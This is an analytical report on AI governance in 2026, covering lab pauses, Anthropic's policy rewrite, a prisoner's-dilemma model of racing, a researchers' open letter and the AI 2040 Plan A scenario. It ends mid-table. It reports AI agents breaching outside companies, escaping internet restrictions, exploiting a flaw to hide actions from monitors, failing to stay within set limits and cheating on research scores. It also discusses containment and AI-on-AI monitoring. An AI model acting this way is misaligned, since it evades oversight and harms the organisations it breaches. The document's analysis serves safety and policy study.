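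Outside reviewers were still finding gaps in October, when METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the fixes.

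### Anthropic's lost promise

Anthropic had made a stronger commitment than OpenAI, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of a potentially dangerous model if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if a competitor has released a comparable or better model. Semafor describes a wider exception, under which Anthropic would also continue if it had only a small lead.

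Axios attributes the change to Anthropic's wish to stay competitive. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it. If Anthropic stops while others continue, another developer, perhaps a less careful one, will still build the dangerous capability, and Anthropic will have less influence over what happens next. Critics, including people who had recently left AI companies, saw the change as confirmation that competition was affecting what developers were willing to promise.

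The critics are at least right that a promise to pause only when far ahead does little to protect safety in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect it. Several companies were close together in the lead in early 2026, so the exception applied almost as soon as Anthropic wrote it.

But the new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, such as the August report that METR disputed. This gives outsiders information they can check in place of a promise that would have been hard to enforce.

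### What stopped in 2026, and why

The newsletter Transformer headlined its account of the rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses". Within six months, both companies had paused something voluntarily.

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI approved each kind of work separately, under tighter controls |
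| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Some training of OpenAI's latest models | Mainly the breach | Training resumed on more secure systems |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new controls | The Critical threshold | OpenAI moved the work to secure systems and released Astra on 3 September |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | The breach and the threshold | The run restarted under new requirements |
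| Several weeks, reported on 31 August | External hacking tests and riskier training at Anthropic | Probably its own incidents | Work resumed with new safeguards |
| Late September to 1 October | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model's escape to the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back on 18 November |

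OpenAI gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August. The breach probably mattered more for the two-week pause. On 30 July, a week before OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

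Anthropic explained its pause in less detail. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) mentions only safety concerns. An incident is the most likely cause, because the company had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI later said a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which supports the Press Trust of India's explanation.

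Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that people set for it. No capability threshold required the decision, and no harm to anyone outside the company had forced it. This is the most encouraging decision in the table because OpenAI acted on a test result before anything went wrong in public.

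OpenAI doesn't mention outside pressure in its explanations, but a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to admit to it. The clearest case of outside influence is the weeks of government testing that delayed GPT-5.6's release but didn't stop development.

Most of these pauses ended within weeks, and each company decided for itself when to restart. They show that a developer will stop to repair its defences, but none tested whether it would give up its competitive position.

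### Why each company races

A simple game shows why a longer pause is harder. Two firms each choose to pause or race, and invented scores show how good each outcome is for each firm.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

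An unconditional promise to pause doesn't help, because the rival can race and get 4. A promise to pause only as long as the rival does works better. If both firms make this promise and each can see at once what the other is doing, neither can race alone for long. The only lasting outcomes are then both pausing, for 3 each, and both racing, for 2 each, so both firms prefer to pause.

In practice, a firm might cheat in secret. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other firm to start racing too. The cheat then gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, so on average cheating is worth

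**4 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 4 − 2q**

That is less than 3 when q is above one half, so inspectors have to catch cheats more often than they miss them.

Each firm must also believe that its rival will keep the promise. Suppose q is 75 percent. A firm that pauses gets 3 if its rival does too, and an average of 1.75 if the rival cheats. A firm that cheats gets 2.5 against an honest rival and 2 against another cheat. If p is the chance that the rival is honest, pausing is better when

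**3p + 1.75 × (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p)**

which means p must be above one third. Verification makes a joint pause possible, but two firms that deeply distrust each other will still race.

A government could remove the firms' need to trust each other. If it can reliably detect racing and imposes a fine of more than 1 point on any firm that races, pausing becomes the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does.

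A public breach makes racing less worthwhile for a while, because a company that carries on as before risks lawsuits, new laws and nervous investors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share offerings in September. That may help explain why they paused without an agreement, and why they restarted once they could point to new safeguards.

Anthropic's February rewrite has the form of a conditional promise but lacks what such a promise needs to work. No rival had promised to pause in return, and nobody could check whether a rival had paused.

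### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, developers coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

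Altman agreed that developers needed to pace themselves and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported, however, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns.

In the game, embedded evaluators raise q, the chance of catching a cheat. Altman's reply shows that one company's offer can prompt another company to match it. But the matching promise was about evaluators and didn't commit either company to slowing down. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company all supported a slowdown, but that it was unclear what they had done to bring one about.

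Evaluators would also have to be free to publish their findings, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's. For a joint pause, evaluators could report only whether the company has started a training run above an agreed size. Rivals could act on that answer without learning any technical secrets.

When more than two firms are involved, one large developer that refuses to pause can tempt all the others to restart. This is why Zuckerberg's reply matters, and why it matters that none of these promises cover Chinese developers.

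The chief executives also disagree about who should have the final say. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares the plans they proposed in July.

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a model, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory.
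- Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to markets and leading models to make them comply.

Amodei's agency comes closest to the fine in the game, because a developer would lose most of the reward for racing if it could not sell the result. But the agency would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

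Companies' lobbying is a useful check on these statements. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Voluntary safeguards are welcome, but they do little to reduce the incentive to race, because a rival can't count on them to last.

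### Planning for the day after a catastrophe

AI companies are preparing for the public's reaction to a disaster as well as discussing how to prevent one. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months (April to October 2027).

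The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly but would run into three problems. Many members of Congress don't understand the technology well, the economy depends heavily on spending on AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download open-weight models capable of harm. Proposals in Congress range from a pause or a ban on superintelligence to a mandatory "kill switch". The kill switch has support in both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system.

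Curi found that the planning includes testing worst cases but focuses on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

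Curi's account relies mostly on unnamed insiders, and later articles about it do little to confirm it independently. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, a security executive, calling Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched". The expected date also deserves caution. The insiders' forecast will have failed if October 2027 passes without a major event, although nobody has defined "major" precisely enough to settle every case.

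The planning is sensible, but its emphasis is worrying. RAND's players needed to know which machines to shut down, who could order it and how to reach the companies. A briefing for Congress provides none of this information. If companies arrive with draft laws the day after a disaster and officials have none, the companies' drafts will have a large advantage. Legislators can avoid this by writing and debating their own emergency bill beforehand, even if they can't yet pass it.

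### Behaviour that would signal a race or a slowdown

A chief executive's call for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen, because it is easy to make and likely whether or not a slowdown follows. Actions that require a company to give something up are stronger evidence. One example is stopping a training run because of a test result, before any incident, especially if outside evaluators must agree before it restarts. Another is a joint pause that continues after a rival releases a better model.

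One sign to watch is how OpenAI handles the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI releases it with evidence that it now stays within its limits, the safety tests are working as intended. If OpenAI releases it without that evidence soon after a competitor's launch, competitive pressure probably determined the timing.

The next version of OpenAI's framework will be another sign to watch. The company announced in August that it would revise the document, just as its models were reaching the highest threshold, Critical. Clearer limits on training or a requirement for outside approval would point to a slowdown, while a higher threshold for Critical or an exception like Anthropic's for when a rival is close would point to a race.

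Some signs of a race would be hard to see from outside. A company under pressure could monitor fewer training runs to save computing power, shorten its safety reviews, or keep its best models for its own research. Embedded evaluators could notice all three, so restricting their access or ending their contracts would itself be a warning sign.

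## The Pacing the Frontier letter and what researchers can do

People who work at AI companies can notice a shortened safety review or a worrying test result from an unreleased model long before outsiders do. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter asking the US government to prepare in case AI progress has to slow down.

### What the letter asked for

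The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They believe that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter does not call for a pause or specify any tools, trigger or deadline.

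In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the letter's broad support to this wording. People could sign if they thought preparation was sensible, even if they saw no need to slow down yet or disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The count reached 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*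 (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). About 86 percent of those 1,324 people had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers probably gathered most of the names before publishing the letter.

OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The OpenAI and Anthropic endorsements did not commit either company to any action.

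The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder quotes Google's Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but who signed because he prefers having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

### Separating the letter from the breach

OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's first pauses came within days of the letter, but the company would probably have paused without it, because Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training.

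The letter's request has produced little so far. The White House accord covers companies' internal controls but not the speed of development. The US-China talks might eventually lead to pacing tools, but the aims officials have described concern testing, accidents and human control.

The letter may have had more influence on executives. Amodei signed it, and six weeks later he proposed that developers coordinate their pace. The breach and Anthropic's own incidents gave him other reasons, but by then he also knew that senior people at rival companies had publicly accepted the idea. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed partly to create this "common knowledge". In the pausing game, a firm pauses only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep a promise. A rival's signature is weak evidence of that, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing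 a request to the government.

### What one researcher can do

The easiest option is to warn colleagues, but a warning helps only if it reaches somebody who can stop the work. In May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent breaking its restrictions, but the leaders in charge did not understand the problem before the July breach.

Signing a letter with many others is safer than speaking alone because a company can't easily punish a thousand people, but it takes more courage when the employer disagrees with the letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand employees who urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had turned down.

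Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Individuals can refuse work too. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of Google engineers had declined to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed it. Those engineers were hard to replace. Most American employees have no general right to refuse lawful work, so their employers can dismiss them for refusing.

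Researchers can also test systems independently. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring that its own staff had missed, but both groups needed the company's permission and had to accept limits on what they studied. Anyone can test a public model without an invitation, though the developer's terms of service may forbid some tests, and a researcher who breaks those terms can lose access.

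### Reporting wrongdoing, and who has legal protection

In July 2024, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Federal law protects people who report certain kinds of lawbreaking, such as securities fraud, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal, so those protections often don't apply.

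California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. This protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to someone in the company with power over them or the problem. The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally. Separately, the act requires developers to report serious incidents.

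An engineer who trains models and posts a warning on social media would probably have no protection under this law. Legislators could protect everyone who works on advanced models, including contractors, since the first person to notice a danger may not be on a safety team.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

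Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. Giving up shares in a company preparing to go public is good evidence that he meant what he said. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

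*Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already called for AI regulation, so the resignation may have influenced the timing of his announcement more than his position.

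### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

Researchers can also advise governments directly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published on 28 September. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress happen in months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Automation could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help to build better AI systems.

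Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports the paper's tentative estimate that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that Hinton and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. Scarce computing power, slow training runs, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could each prevent it.

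Their advice is much more specific than the letter's. They say governments should first find out how far companies have automated AI research, by placing auditors inside them and requiring them to report figures regularly. Governments should then develop ways to limit the speed of AI development, such as safety requirements for continuing it, the power to shut down risky experiments, and methods for verifying international agreements. Governments should also write emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and a loss of control over AI.

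The reporting requirements are the most robust part of this advice. They would reveal slow progress to a government as reliably as fast progress, and they are a small burden compared with a speed limit. The paper adds little independent support to the letter, because Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta put their names to both. The paper's authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers have not promised to follow the advice.

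### Research priorities depend on the scenario

Which research is most useful depends on which of Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty turns out to be right. In the optimistic case, misuse and social disruption deserve more attention than alignment. In the intermediate case, better alignment methods are very valuable. In the pessimistic case, the most valuable result is evidence strong enough to persuade companies and governments to stop.

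The choice of work also depends on timelines. A doctoral student who starts a five-year project today will finish too late to contribute if AI automates research within two years. The table lists suggested work for each combination.

| Difficulty | AGI in a few years | AGI in a few decades |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Prevent misuse and plan for job losses | Help laws and institutions adapt |
| Intermediate | Monitor and restrain current types of system | Develop new training methods and teach new researchers |
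| Pessimistic | Demonstrate failures and prepare ways to pause | Build lasting agreements and the means to verify them |

A simple model shows why the field as a whole should usually spread its effort. Suppose 100 researchers choose between a project that pays off only if timelines are short, which has a probability of 40 percent, and one that pays off only if they are long. The value of a project grows with the square root of its staff, so four times as many people produce twice as much. If everyone bets on long timelines, the expected value is

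**0.6 × √100 = 6**

If they split evenly, it is

**0.4 × √50 + 0.6 × √50 ≈ 7.1**

The even split does better because the first 50 people on a project achieve more than the next 50. But if a project needs at least 60 people to produce anything, the even split achieves nothing, and preparing for only one scenario is better. Building a secure data centre for inspecting models may require a minimum team size like this, but looking for flaws in existing models does not.

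Individuals have a stronger reason to bet on one scenario, because expertise takes years to build and someone who changes direction with every forecast will never build it. The field can still cover several scenarios if different people bet on different ones. Someone choosing a scenario should consider both how likely it is and how many others have already bet on it. Work for short timelines has an earlier deadline, which is a good reason to do some of it first.

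### When AI does the alignment research

Automation could change which human work is worth doing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

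Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

**share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

A model that improves from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap to 100. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which drops sharply when any one share is small. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of only 0.3. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

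The best-scoring method for each fault also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

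The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents are cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five of them cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computing used for training, while one human researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

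Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better than the 28 people they recruited. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, so an outside replication would be valuable.

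The study's most important limit is that every fault in it already had a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no reliable test, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Researchers must instead judge from indirect evidence, which people often misread. Agents that learn from human approval may then make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

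Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also worry about combining evidence. If two independent checks each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, both will miss it 1 percent of the time. But if the same AI designed both checks and they share a blind spot, both could miss it up to 10 percent of the time. A developer that assumed the checks were independent could then underestimate the risk by a factor of ten and release a dangerous system.

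The value of human effort is therefore shifting from problems that have a good test to problems that still need one. Researchers who planned to spend years fine-tuning models against known faults should probably reconsider. Finding new faults, designing tests and deciding whether the evidence justifies a release look like better choices, especially since METR's staff found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful. Humans may not keep this advantage, but in the intermediate case even a few years of good human judgement could matter a great deal.

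### Do signatures and resignations change anything?

Sceptics can point to an open letter from March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading company paused. Some sceptics also see AI companies' warnings as marketing, because the warnings make the products seem all-powerful.

The 2026 letter differs because many of its signatories run the research it describes. This makes it more credible, but it also raises the question of why they don't slow down on their own. Their answer, that rivals would overtake them, is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma. It is also convenient, because it lets an executive support a slowdown and keep racing. Signatories could make the answer more convincing by stating now what their own companies would do if rivals agreed to do the same.

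Resignations risk leaving decisions to less cautious people. Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but stay because they expect nobody else to act responsibly, according to his posts as translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. He considers that an arrogant gamble for a private company to make.

Whether resigning helps depends largely on the researcher's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure did not weaken a safety team. Someone who can block an unsafe release gives up much more influence by resigning, and would usually do better to stay as long as they really have that power. Researchers can also criticise their employer publicly without leaving, as Hubinger has.

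### What researchers' behaviour reveals

Employees' behaviour may become a more useful sign as companies keep more of their best systems to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

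But people who work at AI companies are not a neutral sample. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join AI companies. Company shares and confidentiality agreements also keep some worried employees quiet, so a month without public warnings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

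With thousands of people working on advanced AI, at least one public resignation a year is likely in almost any scenario. Several members of one safety team leaving within a few weeks and giving the same specific reason would be much stronger evidence of a problem. A rise in confidential reports to regulators, which bring no publicity to the people who make them, would also be much stronger evidence. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports that protected AI staff make under the state's law.

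## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario for a US-China agreement

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, almost three weeks before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. The scenario, covered that day in Axios' *First look* (2026), proposes specific tools and dates for slowing AI down. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back the most advanced AI for about a decade. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without a deal.

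### How the plan differs from a forecast

Unlike *AI 2027*, the new scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*. The scenario assumes that the US government makes only good choices, while China and all other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

This assumption skips the hardest step, which is getting a real president to try the plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. He is right that the scenario isn't evidence that a deal will happen, but it can show what a willing president would need to have ready.

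The reasoning is easiest to follow backwards from the ending, as in the theories of victory that Katzke recommends.

- To build superintelligence safely, people first need AI systems they can trust to help.
- To develop those, they need years of research using AI at the level of top human experts, which is capable enough to be useful and still weak enough to contain.
- To stop at that level for years, every leading developer has to accept the same limit.
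- Rivals will accept it only if they can check on each other, so governments must know where nearly all advanced chips are and what they are computing.
- The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. To have it in place in 2030, as the scenario does, engineers must start by 2028 at the latest.

The last step gives governments and companies something to do now, whoever wins the next election.

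The scenario's schedule may already be too slow. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. By November, his group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the scenario's deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. US regulation could start sooner than a deal, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American progress.

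### From a halt to superintelligence

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its stages on Astral Codex Ten.

- **2029:** after an election dominated by AI, the US proposes joint regulation to China. Both countries declare their chips and stop training new models, while people keep using the existing ones.
- **2030:** the monitoring equipment is ready. An international consortium decides which training methods are too dangerous to use, and each government enforces the rules on its own companies.
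- **Early 2030s:** training resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
- **Mid-2030s:** the limit stops rising at about the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment and most other problems.
- **Around 2040:** once researchers are certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. People keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows.

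During the research years, safety depends mainly on containment. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the limit on AI capabilities has to stay below that level.

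Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough for alignment research, because a capable AI with bad goals could hide them until it was too late. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years. The plan therefore depends on AIs checking other AIs, which risks the shared blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

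Waiting indefinitely has its own risks. The agreement might not last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. Hidden projects would also have more time, and if training comes to need less computing power, a university's computers could eventually be enough to train dangerous AI.

### Who has to do what

| Actor | What the plan requires |
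|---|---|
| US government | Propose the deal, admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres, regulate American developers and support people who lose their jobs |
| Chinese government | Declare its chips, admit American inspectors and hold Chinese developers to the same limit |
| Other countries | Follow the rules with little say in them, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth |
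| AI companies | Publish their training methods, train only in monitored data centres and keep the leading models off the internet as downloads |
| Researchers | Build the monitoring equipment, then test the containment and study alignment in public |

The most unusual requirement is that companies publish their methods, which the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency". This would let outsiders see which values a company trains into its models, and weaken the incentive to race, because no company could keep a discovery to itself. The leading companies would lose much of their profit. The AI Futures Project expects them to oppose the deal strongly, according to passages the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*.

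### Checking a limit on training

Inspectors can count chips, whereas an algorithm isn't visible from outside a building. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because advanced AI requires it. Only a few companies design the best chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments could require every new chip to go to a licensed buyer.

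To find existing chips, inspectors would start with the largest data centres, which can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of the chips. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each country could check the other's monitoring equipment. During the first halt, the equipment would only have to confirm that the chips were running finished models and not training new ones. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

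The missing 1.5 percent matters less than it might seem. China has about 8 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal, so hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would give it

**0.015 × 8% = 0.12 percent**

of the world's total. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, a hidden project with a hundredth of a leading company's computing power would need about 25 years to do what the company could do in one. Published algorithms would help the hidden project, but the group still expects it to need more than a decade.

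Some kinds of AI would be much harder to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A treaty could therefore limit training in data centres without restricting armed drones. Harack also argues that research done now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

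To deter cheating, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

### Growth, the dividend and the odds of success

Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33. Governments then hold growth to one doubling a year by limiting computing power and selling permits to use it. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. A footnote in the scenario has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, which means an average yearly factor of

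**200^(1/10) ≈ 1.70**

or growth of 70 percent a year. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected 2.5 percent for the United States. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case, in which output is only 32 percent higher by 2030.

The permits pay for the citizens' dividend, an equal payment to every American. It starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Alexander, though one critic of the plan gives the 2035 figure as $1 million. The larger amount is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. For about 340 million people, it would cost

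**340 million × $1.6 million ≈ $544 trillion**

a year, or 18 times what the American economy produces now. At one doubling a year, output would take just over four years to grow 18-fold, and in the scenario growth is still below that rate in 2032–33. Alexander says the amounts allow for steep falls in prices, which may explain part of the difference.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive slower growth. The limit on training probably would. The political bargain is less likely to, because the plan relies on a huge surplus to compensate workers, companies and other countries. With ordinary growth, a government would have to choose which of them to leave without full compensation.

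The scenario's authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent. Friedman adds that their analysis gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be

**1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6 percent a year**

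Using the higher range, the chance that a deal starts and stays sound for ten years is roughly 3 to 10 percent (0.05 × 0.52 to 0.20 × 0.52). Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Conditions for a deal and signs before 2029

The first five conditions in the table have to hold for the plan to start, and the other five for it to last.

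| Condition | Sign that could appear before 2029 |
|---|---|
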